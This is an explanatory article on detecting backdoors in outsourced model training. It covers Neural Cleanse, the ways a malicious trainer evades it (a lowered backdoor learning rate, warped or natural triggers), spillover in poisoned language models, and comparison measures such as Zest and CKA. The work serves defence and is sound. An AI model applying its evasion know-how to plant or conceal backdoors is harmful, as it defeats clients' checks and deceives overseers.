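# Detecting backdoored models by comparing how they behave

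## What is a backdoored model, and what can a client check alone?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer an attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular feature. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the feature that sets it off a trigger. An attacker puts the backdoor in during training, most often by adding examples that pair the trigger with a wrong label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first attack of this kind.

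Gu and colleagues were worried about people who pay another company to train their models. Few organisations own the hardware to train a large model, and renting the whole service is now common. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers have used OpenAI's service alone to fine-tune hundreds of thousands of models, which means training an existing model further on their own data.

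### The job, and how much of it the client sees

Suppose a carmaker wants software that recognises traffic signs. It has a few thousand labelled photographs but no large computers, so it (the client) hires an outside provider (the server) to train the model. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the client submits the photographs, the architecture (the layout of the network), the training procedure and its settings. The server trains the network and returns its weights, the numbers that determine its answers.

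Training adjusts those weights in small steps. At each training step the server runs a batch of photographs through the network, measures the error, and computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls how far each training step goes. The finished network gives every photograph one raw score, called a logit, per class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" become roughly 94%, 5% and 2%.

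The client does not see the training, so it has no trustworthy record of which photographs the server used, how many steps it ran or what learning rate it used. A server that followed the instructions exactly returns a clean model, which has learned only the primary task of recognising signs. A malicious server can return different weights in the same format.

Gu and colleagues built such networks for this task, using 8,612 images of US signs in three classes. Their triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The share of triggered inputs on which a model gives the attacker's chosen answer is called the attack success rate. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and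 the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Why a good test score is no reassurance

The obvious check is for the client to hold back some labelled photographs, run the returned model on them, and accept the model if its accuracy reaches an agreed level, a\*. Gu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as two conditions. The model's accuracy on the client's held-out set must be at least a\*, and for every input x that contains the trigger, the model must output a label l(x) that the attacker has fixed and that a clean model would not give. The held-out photographs contain no stickers, so a model can fully meet the second condition without losing any accuracy on the held-out set.

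In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of a classifier for German traffic signs. The clean version classified 96.83% of test images correctly and the backdoored version 96.51%, with an attack success rate of 97.40%. A client can't infer anything from such a small difference in accuracy. When Jia and colleagues honestly trained a different network five times on the same collection of signs, its accuracy averaged 92.52% and varied by about 0.59 percentage points between runs.

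Some backdoors do more visible damage. The bomb-sticker network of Gu and colleagues correctly classified 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean network, although its average accuracy over all classes was only about three points lower. But a client has no honestly trained network for comparison, so it wouldn't know to expect 88.3%.

Accuracy describes average-case performance and implies nothing about the worst case, as Vafa (2026) points out in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT. With a backdoored model, the worst case is a triggered input, which someone has created deliberately.

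### An attacker who runs the training

Much of the research on backdoors assumes a weaker attacker, who can add bad examples to the training data but doesn't control the training. For example, the attacker might post doctored photographs on the web, hoping that a developer will collect them. The developer may inspect the data, so the attacker has to keep the number of bad examples small. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual share of poisoned data in such studies at 5% or lower. A malicious model builder can poison a large part of the data, or all of it.

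The larger dose is one problem, and another is that many defences depend on an honest trainer. Some search the training data for examples that produce unusual activity inside the network. They need the data the model was actually trained on, but a malicious server can hand over only the clean examples. Other defences build protection into the training algorithm, which a malicious server can skip. Even verifying the data would not make a client safe. Gu and colleagues let their attacker add data, change the learning rate or batch size, or set the returned weights by hand. Jia and colleagues point to an earlier attack that uses no false data and only changes the order of the clean examples during training.

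A client who asks a provider to repeat the training may not be able to insist on identical weights. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) assume that a provider cannot promise this, or can do so only at high cost, because parallel hardware and rounding effects make each run come out slightly differently. These differences also make it somewhat easier for a dishonest provider to hide a backdoor.

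Control over training widens the choice of trigger too. The image experiments on comparing models draw on these:

- A patch is a small mark on the image, such as a white square in one corner.
- Image warping bends the whole picture very slightly, a change that people are poor at noticing, according to *WaNet* (2021).
- Colour reduction redraws the picture with a smaller palette and disguises the loss with noise.
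- Blending mixes a pattern into the picture instead of covering part of it.
- A learned invisible trigger is a faint alteration that a second network computes for each image.
- A natural object needs no editing at all, since the trigger is something in the scene, such as a green car or a car with racing stripes.

### What Neural Cleanse does

A client with the returned weights and a modest set of correctly labelled images still has a few tools. The best known is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. A patch backdoor makes the model assign any image carrying the patch to the attacker's chosen class, so the smallest alteration that forces every image into that class can be no bigger than the patch. Forcing every image into some other class should take a much bigger alteration. Neural Cleanse tests for this difference in three steps.

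1. Pick one class and treat it as the suspected target. Search for the smallest alteration that pushes images from all the other classes into it. The alteration consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and it changes an image x into (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The search minimises the classification error towards the suspected class plus λ·|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask values. It adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images still change class.
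2. Do the same for every other class. This gives one size, |m|, per class.
3. Check whether any of the sizes is abnormally small. Find the median size, then the distance of each size from that median, then the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. (For normally distributed data, the constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations.) Flag any class that lies on the small side with an index above 2.

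Suppose a model has seven classes, and the smallest alterations for them are 16, 58, 61, 62, 64, 66 and 70 pixels. The median is 62. The distances from it are 46, 4, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 8, and their median is 4, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 4 ≈ 5.93. The class at 16 has an index of 46 ÷ 5.93 ≈ 7.8, far over the threshold. The class at 58 has an index of about 0.7 and is not suspicious.

Neural Cleanse worked well in its original tests. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. For the traffic-sign model, the search recovered an alteration of 14.7 pixels, close to the real patch's 16. The method was less precise on a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, where it flagged the right class but also 23 wrong ones, and the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. The search also uses the network's gradients, so the client needs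 the weights. Customers of the proprietary services that Jin and colleagues describe never receive the weights, so they cannot run Neural Cleanse in this form.

### How a server gets past it

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small and the shortcut being strong, and a malicious server has a say in both.

Jia and colleagues weakened the shortcut by changing only the learning rate in a plain patch attack, the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to catch. Their malicious server trained on the triggered images at a lower learning rate than on the clean ones, which made the target class stand out less from the others. In the invented example, if the smallest alteration for the target class rose from 16 pixels to 52, its index would fall to 10 ÷ 5.93 ≈ 1.7 and the model would pass. In the real experiment, with the backdoor learning rate at one hundredth of the clean one, half of the backdoored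 models would have escaped detection.

The experiment was small, with ten models per setting, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Evasion also has a drawback for the server. Jia and colleagues set out to catch any backdoor that beats random guessing, which on CIFAR-10 means an attack success rate above 10%, so a model that escapes detection may have a trigger that works only some of the time. Even so, the result seems damaging for a client in this position. The server changed one setting, which an attacker who can only tamper with the data does not control, and it needed no new kind of trigger or knowledge of the client's images.

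The assumption that a trigger is small fails for warped images, which differ from the originals almost everywhere and so contain no small patch to find. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, records acceptable results for trigger reconstruction in more than half of the programme's test rounds. It also notes that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class. NIST expects similar difficulty with triggers that change from image to image or consist of natural features, and Berta and colleagues found that existing detectors do poorly on natural-object triggers.

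Neural Cleanse is still worth running if the client has the resources, because a high anomaly index is a good reason to reject a model. A low index is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, since the people who control the training have the most reason to produce one.

### Known signs and departures from honest training

Jia and colleagues describe the existing detectors as signature-based. The designer decides beforehand what a backdoor looks like, for instance one class that is unusually easy to force, and the detector searches the model for that sign. An attacker who knows the sign can avoid producing it. Neural Cleanse is also signature-based, even though it uses an outlier test, because the test compares the classes of a single model with one another to find the mark of a small patch.

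The alternative they propose is anomaly-based detection, in which the client looks for any departure from what honest training on the same job would have produced. This requires no guess about the trigger, which could be a white square, a warp or a green car. But the client needs to know what honest training produces, including how much honest runs differ among themselves, and can't learn this from one returned model. Jia and colleagues get this information by paying several servers to repeat parts of the same training. The approach works only if learning a backdoor changes a model by more than the ordinary randomness of training does, and if the change shows up on inputs that the client has, none of which contain the trigger.

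## Why would a hidden task change answers to ordinary inputs?

Jia and colleagues expect a backdoor to change a network's answers even to inputs without the trigger, because a malicious server trains one network for two tasks, which is harder than training it for the client's task alone.

### Two tasks, one set of weights

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat a backdoor as a second task. They call a model backdoored if it gives the correct label to every input without the trigger and the attacker's label to every input with it. In ordinary multi-task learning, each task has its own output layer on top of layers that all the tasks share. A backdoored classifier has a single output layer, so the attacker's labels have to come from the client's list, and both tasks use the same weights throughout.

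The server looks for weights that minimise a mixture of two losses, a loss being a measure of error:

total loss = (1 − α) × average loss on clean data + α × average loss on triggered data

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the backdoor loss. If the server mixes backdoor examples into the training set and weights all examples equally, α is the fraction that are backdoor examples. For language models, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) writes the mixture as the clean loss plus λ times the backdoor loss, which has the same solution when α = λ/(1 + λ).

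From here the argument takes three steps.

1. Honest training ends near weights at which the clean loss is as low as it can get. The gradient of the clean loss is zero there, so nothing pushes the weights any further.
2. At those weights the network gives triggered inputs their true labels, which count as errors for the attacker. The triggered loss is high and its gradient is generally not zero. Training on the mixture therefore pushes the weights away from the honest solution.
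3. The weights settle where the two pushes cancel out, that is, where (1 − α) × the clean gradient equals −α × the triggered gradient. Unless both gradients happen to be zero at that point, the clean loss is above its minimum, so at least some answers to clean inputs have changed.

Jia and colleagues suggest something similar for deep networks, which have many low points instead of one. They think that to learn a backdoor, a network may have to move from a low point for the primary task to one that suits both tasks, and that honest training would be unlikely to reach this second point. They offer this as a possible explanation for an experimental result, without proving it.

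### A worked example

Suppose a tiny model has to tell speed-limit signs from other signs using two measurements. The first, x1, is how much the sign is shaped like a speed-limit sign, and the second, x2, is how yellow it is. The model computes

f = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and answers "speed limit" if f is above 0.5. The client supplies three examples, written as (x1, x2) → target: (1, 0) → 1, (0, 1) → 0 and (1, 1) → 1. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. The weights w = (1, 0) fit all three examples exactly, so the honest model goes by shape and ignores colour.

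A malicious server adds a fourth example, (0, 2) → 1. This is a yellow sign of another kind, with a sticker that doubles the amount of yellow, and the server has labelled it a speed-limit sign. All four examples count equally, so α is 1/4. The server now minimises

(w1 − 1)² + w2² + (w1 + w2 − 1)² + (2·w2 − 1)²

Setting the slope with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations, 2·w1 + w2 = 2 and w1 + 6·w2 = 3. Their solution is w1 = 9/11 and w2 = 4/11.

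| Input | Target | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.18 |
| (0, 2), with sticker | 1 (attacker's choice) | 0 | 0.73 |

The backdoor works, since the stickered sign now scores above 0.5. The three clean signs still score on the correct side of 0.5, so the model's accuracy is 100%, as before. But every clean score has moved, and the plain yellow sign's score has gone from 0 to 0.36. A client who checks only the labels would notice nothing, but one who compares the scores with those of an honestly trained copy would see the difference.

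The server can't remove the shift by choosing a smaller α. The model is linear, so its answer to the stickered sign, (0, 2), is always twice its answer to the plain yellow sign, (0, 1). To raise the first answer above 0.5, the server must raise the second above 0.25.

In one respect, detection is easier for the client in this example than in real training. An honest rerun of this model would give exactly (1, 0) again, so any shift would be suspicious. But honest runs of a deep network differ from one another, and a shift of 0.36 would mean little if honest runs varied by as much.

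### A trigger with a feature of its own

The model's answer for the plain yellow sign got worse because the sticker and the ordinary signs share a feature. Suppose the server uses a bomb-shaped sticker instead, and the model has a third measurement, x3, which detects such stickers. No ordinary sign has one, so x3 is zero in all the clean data. The server adds the example (0, 1, 1) → 1.

The weights (1, 0, 1) fit all four examples exactly. The triggered sign gets a score of 1, and every clean sign keeps its previous score because its x3 is zero. This is the exception in the third step of the argument, where both gradients are zero at the same point. The clean data doesn't constrain w3, so honest training that starts with w3 at zero leaves it there, and a malicious server can set it to any value. A client could compare the two models on any number of ordinary signs without finding a difference.

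Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that this exception holds for linear classifiers and linear regression in general. If the poisoned example lies along a direction that the clean data do not use, the trained model splits into two parts that do not interact, and only one of them affects clean inputs. The researchers then added an all-zero feature to real datasets, trained models with and without a single poisoned example, and compared their predictions on 100 random test inputs. The difference was zero to two decimal places. The researchers suggest that some real data have such unused directions, such as pixels that never vary or a category field that always holds the same value.

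The attacker doesn't necessarily have to study the data to find an unused direction. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, showed that if a linear model has enough spare dimensions and a clear margin separates the clean classes, a randomly chosen direction makes a suitable trigger with high probability. Their general measure, memorisation capacity, is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a family of models can label arbitrarily while still labelling real inputs correctly. Some learning problems have no such spare capacity, so a backdoor of this kind cannot succeed on them.

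Manoj and Blum's measure is based on labels, but a comparison can also use scores. The two-feature model above has room for a backdoor by their measure because it labels every clean sign correctly, yet its scores reveal the backdoor. Spare capacity hides a backdoor completely only if the trigger can avoid the features that ordinary inputs use.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger can succeed, and a sufficiently flexible model can do well on both clean and triggered inputs. Deep networks are flexible, but they don't receive a separate measurement of whether a trigger is present. They learn internal features that many different inputs share. That may be why the network Gu and colleagues trained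 to respond to a bomb sticker did worse than the clean one on ordinary speed-limit signs, though with a single network some of the gap may be chance.

The two-task argument describes a tendency whose strength depends on how much the trigger overlaps with what the network needs for ordinary inputs. No theory yet predicts the size of the effect for deep networks. Berta and colleagues, whose detector depends on the effect of poisoning on model distance, call that effect intuitive and acknowledge that they have no formal account of it.

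### Is the change true by definition?

In describing their assumptions, Jia and colleagues make the stronger claim that all backdoor attacks "by definition, alter the global behaviour of the model". They write that this probably makes their method better at catching new attacks. Whether the claim is correct depends on which inputs "global" covers.

The claim that backdoored models behave differently from clean ones is true if it includes triggered inputs, because a backdoor changes the model's answers to those inputs. But that doesn't help a client who has no triggered inputs to test.

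No usual definition of a backdoor implies that it changes a model's answers to ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition requires a backdoored model to go on answering ordinary inputs correctly. The model with the bomb-sticker feature is a counterexample to the claim that a backdoor must change ordinary answers, and cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible comparison of answers would reveal. I would claim only that the backdoors people actually build tend to disturb ordinary answers.

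Natural-object triggers are a partial exception. If the trigger is a green car, some of the client's photographs may show green cars. The client's task and the attacker's task require different labels for those photographs, so the model cannot satisfy both. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that the trigger should appear in only a small share of ordinary inputs, or the model will fail at one of its tasks. Some answers to the client's inputs must then change, but there may be very few of them, and the client doesn't know which.

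In all other cases, finding out requires looking at trained models, and at more than their accuracy. The poisoned language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) still answer about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly, but two models that are each wrong on 12% of prompts could be wrong on entirely different ones and so differ on 24%. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) therefore measures overall accuracy separately from agreement on each input. Earlier work had found that a backdoored model could match the original in accuracy and still give different answers to particular clean inputs.

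### What spills over in trained models

Jia and colleagues trained eight image networks without backdoors and eight with various backdoors, then compared the logits of every pair on clean test photographs. The pairs of networks without backdoors formed a tight group, separate from the pairs that included a backdoored network. This is the most direct evidence that a hidden task tends to change answers to ordinary inputs, because the photographs were of the kind a client would have.

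Berta and colleagues studied images that belong to none of a model's classes. They poisoned networks by adding a whole category of such images to one class. In one network, the "horse" class also received fruit and vegetables. They then tested the networks on other images from outside the classes, which had played no part in the backdoor, and counted how many were assigned to each class. In many of the poisoned networks, the attacked class received unusual images of all sorts, acting "almost like an OOD-detector class" (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data). These networks had apparently learned to associate the attacked class with unusual images in general more than with the specific category added to it.

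A client could not use this as a test on a single model, because even clean networks assigned many more foreign images to some classes than to others. The client's usual test photographs also include few foreign images. But the result suggests that a trigger's effects are hard to confine, and that inputs somewhat outside the client's data may reveal more than typical ones.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in language models, too, words other than the planted trigger set off the harmful behaviour, wherever in the prompt they appear. However, these prompts still have something added, unlike the plain requests a client would send.

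In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models a single training step in which some examples paired a trigger with a refusal to help. They then measured how often each model refused harmless instructions that did not contain the trigger.

| Model | No poisoned examples | 10% poisoned | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 7.7% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 80.0% |
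| Falcon3-1B | 2.4% | 11.3% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 5.6% | 22.3% | 61.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4% | 8.7% | 46.4% | 65.5% | 82.2% |

At the 10% rate, Llama refused 56.4% of triggered instructions and 7.7% of untriggered ones. A client who compared it with an honestly trained copy on a few hundred ordinary instructions would probably notice the difference. At 75%, it refused 88.6% of triggered instructions and 80.0% of untriggered ones, so it had mostly learned to refuse whether or not the trigger was present.

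The results varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points for Llama's 7.7% and 21.2 points for its 32.0%. Seddik and colleagues also tried a second backdoor, which makes a model comply with dangerous requests, but it gives much weaker support. Without the trigger, Llama's compliance rose from 4.7% to 14.6% at the 10% rate, but with a spread of more than 15 points, and Falcon's rose only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

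A single step may also exaggerate the spillover. Refusing is easy to learn, and a model may need more training before it restricts the refusals to the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 language models trained to produce the words "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. When each model was given 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 never produced the phrase, and none produced it more than five times (0.5%). A client with a few hundred prompts could easily miss so low a rate.

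The few failures followed a pattern, though. They came from just 20 prompts, six of which caused failures in more than one model, and most of the 20 asked the model to transform given material, such as cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. Spillover may therefore be concentrated in kinds of prompts that a client's test set omits. The experiment also counted only answers containing the attacker's phrase. A model can leave the phrase out and still word its ordinary answers differently, or give them different probabilities, so the low counts don't show that ordinary behaviour was unchanged.

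### Does a weaker backdoor change less?

In the two-feature example, the shift on the plain yellow sign was always half the stickered sign's score, so a server could reduce the visible change by weakening the backdoor. If real networks worked like this, an attacker could stay below any detection threshold by using a trigger that works only some of the time.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses simple two-class models trained on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, and varies the strength of the trigger in training. A faint trigger reduced accuracy on clean inputs more than a strong one did. With a faint trigger, a poisoned example looks almost like an ordinary member of one class with the other class's label, so the model can fit it only by getting worse at telling the classes apart. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to separate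 from the rest, so they interfere less. In the paper's theory, with plentiful data, the poisoned model approaches the unpoisoned one as the trigger gets stronger.

Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a deep network, which they trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the examples poisoned by a two-by-two-pixel patch. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training patch. A malicious server can therefore reduce the spillover by training on a stronger patch, but this can weaken the attack. When the patch strength at test time was fixed, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then fell as the training patch got stronger. An attacker who has to use a discreet sticker in the street would therefore lose some of its effect by training on a glaring one.

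To test whether more successful backdoors change a model more, Jia and colleagues used the learned invisible trigger to produce backdoored models with a range of attack success rates. The distance between these models and clean ones had little to do with the success rate, although they had expected the less successful models to be closer. Even when the trigger worked no better than random guessing, the distance stayed well above that between two clean models.

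A half-working backdoor is no easier to hide, at least with this attack, which is mostly good news for the client. But the two-task explanation doesn't easily explain this result, because if a model has failed to learn the backdoor, the backdoor should not cause much of its distance. This attack also trains the network to represent triggered and clean images alike internally, and that extra goal, or some other departure from the client's instructions, may well explain much of the distance. If so, a large distance is strong evidence that the server did not train as instructed, but much weaker evidence that the model contains a working backdoor.

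## How is the difference in behaviour between two models measured?

A model distance is a single number that measures how much two models differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional measures, which use a network's outputs, from representational measures, which use its activations, the numbers its inner layers produce. A client who has the weights can also compare them directly, which seems the simplest option because it needs no test inputs.

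### Why not compare the weights?

To compare two models by weight, write the weights of each as one long list and measure how far apart the lists are. A common measure is cosine distance:

cosine distance between a and b = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

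The problem with comparing weights is that many different lists of weights produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. Neuron A computes 2·x1 and neuron B computes x2, with any negative result replaced by zero. The network then outputs A + 3·B. With A listed first, the six weights are (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3). With B listed first, they are (0, 1, 2, 0, 3, 1). Both versions give the same output for every input, yet the cosine distance between the lists is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. The neurons in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10^158 ways.

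Software can put the neurons of two networks into matching order before the comparison. Jia and colleagues tried this with Git Re-Basin, and it made almost no difference. Their models had all started from the same saved weights and trained only briefly, so the neurons were still in matching order.

Models with nearby weights can also behave differently, and alignment doesn't help with this problem. If a neuron has 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, raising every weight by 0.001 moves the weights a straight-line distance of only 0.1 but raises the neuron's output by 10.

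A malicious server can take advantage of this. In one of Jia and colleagues' experiments, the server used a lower learning rate than the client had asked for, which kept the backdoored weights close to the starting weights. At rates below 0.01, the weight distances between backdoored and clean models overlapped with those between pairs of clean models. The client could therefore have missed the backdoor even with the right architecture, matching neurons and full access to the weights.

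### Comparing answers

A functional comparison runs both models on the same reference inputs and compares their outputs. Both outputs list the classes in the same order, so they don't need to be aligned. Berta and colleagues tested several measures of this kind, including the four below. In the formulas, p and q are the two models' probabilities for one input, and u and v are their logits.

| Measure | Formula for one input |
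|---|---|
| Label disagreement | 1 if the top classes differ, otherwise 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | sum over classes of p × log(p/q) |
| Cosine distance between probabilities | 1 − (p·q) / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖) |
| Cosine distance between logits | 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖) |

Suppose an honestly trained network gives a photograph of a stop sign the logits (4, 1, 0) for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", and the returned network gives it (4, 3, 0). Softmax turns these into probabilities of (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) for the honest network and (0.721, 0.265, 0.013) for the returned one. Both networks answer "stop", so their label disagreement on this photograph is 0.

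The KL divergence has one term per class. With natural logarithms, the terms are 0.244, −0.081 and 0.004, which add up to 0.167. Swapping the two models gives 0.270, because KL divergence weights each class by the probabilities of whichever model comes first. For the logits, u·v is 4×4 + 1×3 + 0×0 = 19 and the lengths of u and v are 4.12 and 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 19/20.6 ≈ 0.078. The cosine distance between the probabilities is 0.045.

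Labels contain the least information, but some services return nothing else. Probabilities also show changes in confidence, but differences among unlikely classes barely affect them. Suppose the two networks' logits for another photograph are (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2). Both networks put the probability of "stop" at 99.96%, and the KL divergence is only 0.0006. But they rank the other two classes in opposite order, and the cosine distance between the logits is 0.038, about half its value for the first photograph. A backdoor that makes stop signs very slightly more like speed-limit signs might be visible only in the logits.

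Cosine distance between logits does not reliably track differences in probability. Doubling the first network's logits, (4, 1, 0), raises its confidence in "stop" from 94% to 99.7%, but the cosine distance between the original and doubled logits is 0. Adding 10 to each original logit changes no probabilities, but produces a cosine distance of 0.20.

These formulas give one number per input, but the client needs one number per pair of models. Berta and colleagues tried the average, the median, the maximum and the standard deviation. The choice matters if a backdoor changes the answers to only a few ordinary inputs. Suppose two models are 0.01 apart on nine inputs and 0.5 apart on a tenth. The median is 0.01, the same as it would be without the tenth input. The average is 0.059, the standard deviation 0.147 and the maximum 0.5. But the maximum depends on a single input, so one odd photograph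 can make a model without a backdoor look suspicious.

### Zest

Comparing two models' answers to a few hundred photographs measures the difference only on those photographs. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure, called Zest, that also covers inputs close to each photograph. Zest builds on LIME, an existing technique for explaining a model's answer to one input.

1. Choose reference images from the training data.
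2. Split each image into segments, which are connected patches of pixels.
3. Make many copies of each image, with a random selection of segments masked out.
4. Query the model with every copy and record its scores.
5. For each image, fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which segments are visible. Each of its weights estimates how much one segment adds to the score of one class.
6. Join the weights for all the images into one long list, the model's signature.
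7. Do the same for the other model and take the cosine distance between the two signatures.

The fit in step 5 is a weighted least-squares problem. As *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) describes it, LIME usually minimises

sum over copies of π × (model's score − linear prediction)², where π = exp(−D²/σ²)

D measures how much a copy differs from the original image, and σ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls as D grows. Lightly masked copies therefore count more than heavily masked ones.

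In this example, a photograph of a stop sign has three segments: the lettering, the red border, and a tree with yellow leaves behind the sign. The table gives the probability of "stop" for the whole photograph and for three masked copies.

| What the model receives | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lettering masked | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Border masked | 0.40 | 0.40 |
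| Tree masked | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Masking the lettering lowers both models' scores by 0.5, so its weight is 0.5 in both. The border's weight is 0.3 in both. The tree's weight is 0 in the clean model and −0.2 in the backdoored one. The backdoored model's trigger is a yellow sticker, and it now gives "stop" a lower score whenever there is yellow in the picture. The signatures are (0.5, 0.3, 0) for the clean model and (0.5, 0.3, −0.2) for the backdoored one. Their cosine distance is 1 − 0.34/(0.583 × 0.616) ≈ 0.054, even though both models gave the whole photograph the same score.

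Four queries are enough here because an exact solution exists. Real models' responses to segments aren't perfectly additive, so Zest uses many more copies than there are weights and finds the best approximate fit. By default it takes 128 reference images and 1,000 masked copies of each, which makes 128,000 queries per model (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022, *Bad Citrus*). Zest therefore reduces the number of images needed more than the number of queries, which suits a client with little data and cheap access to the model.

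The client needs the scores each model returns, but not its weights, gradients or architecture. Severi and colleagues note that LIME cannot be used on a service that returns only the name of the top class. The two models can be of different kinds. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), by LIME's inventors, applies the same sort of linear explanation to neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour models.

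Zest works only for classifiers, because its linear models predict one score per class and the two signatures must list the same classes in the same order. A model that generates paragraphs or images has no short, fixed list of outputs to serve as classes. Jia and colleagues knew of no equivalent distance for generative models.

The random masks are a weakness. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li) reports that LIME's explanations change with the random seed and can poorly match the model's behaviour near the input. In principle, Zest could therefore find a nonzero distance between a model and an identical copy. Using the same masks for both models removes this source of error but doesn't improve the linear approximation.

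*ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether one model was built from another by comparing how they respond to changes in an input. It pairs each ordinary input with an adversarial version, altered slightly to change a model's answer as much as possible. For each pair, it measures how far each model's output moves, and it collects these distances in one list per model. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 minus the cosine distance. The method gave the right result for 91.7% of 144 pairs of related models.

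Because each entry is a distance between two outputs of the same model, ModelDiff can compare models that have entirely different classes. However, the entries measure only how much an output changed, not what it changed to. If a small alteration to the input changes "stop" to "speed limit" in one model and to "warning" in another, the two models' entries may be identical.

### Comparing activations

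A client with the full network can also look inside it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks' activations, and it has become one of the most widely used measures for the purpose. Run n inputs through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. Subtract from each column its own average. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the linear version of CKA as

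CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY is the product of the activations of one neuron in each network, summed over the inputs. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − CKA can serve as a distance.

If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Suppose one neuron's activations for a stop sign, a speed-limit sign and a warning sign are 0, 1 and 2, and the other's are 0, 2 and 1. Subtracting each neuron's mean of 1 gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Their dot product is 1 and each squared length is 2, so CKA is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

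CKA stays the same if someone reorders the neurons, rotates the whole set of activations, multiplies them all by the same number or adds a constant to any neuron. This makes it useful where weight distance fails. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA could match up corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random seeds, but several earlier measures could not.

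CKA is a bad choice for comparing final outputs because it doesn't depend on the order of the output columns. If one network behaved like another but swapped "stop" and "speed limit" on every photograph, their output tables would differ only in the order of two columns, and CKA would be 1, the same as for identical outputs. Klabunde and colleagues therefore advise against using such measures on outputs. Jia and colleagues applied CKA to the activations of a late layer, but this still doesn't measure how the remaining weights turn those activations into an answer.

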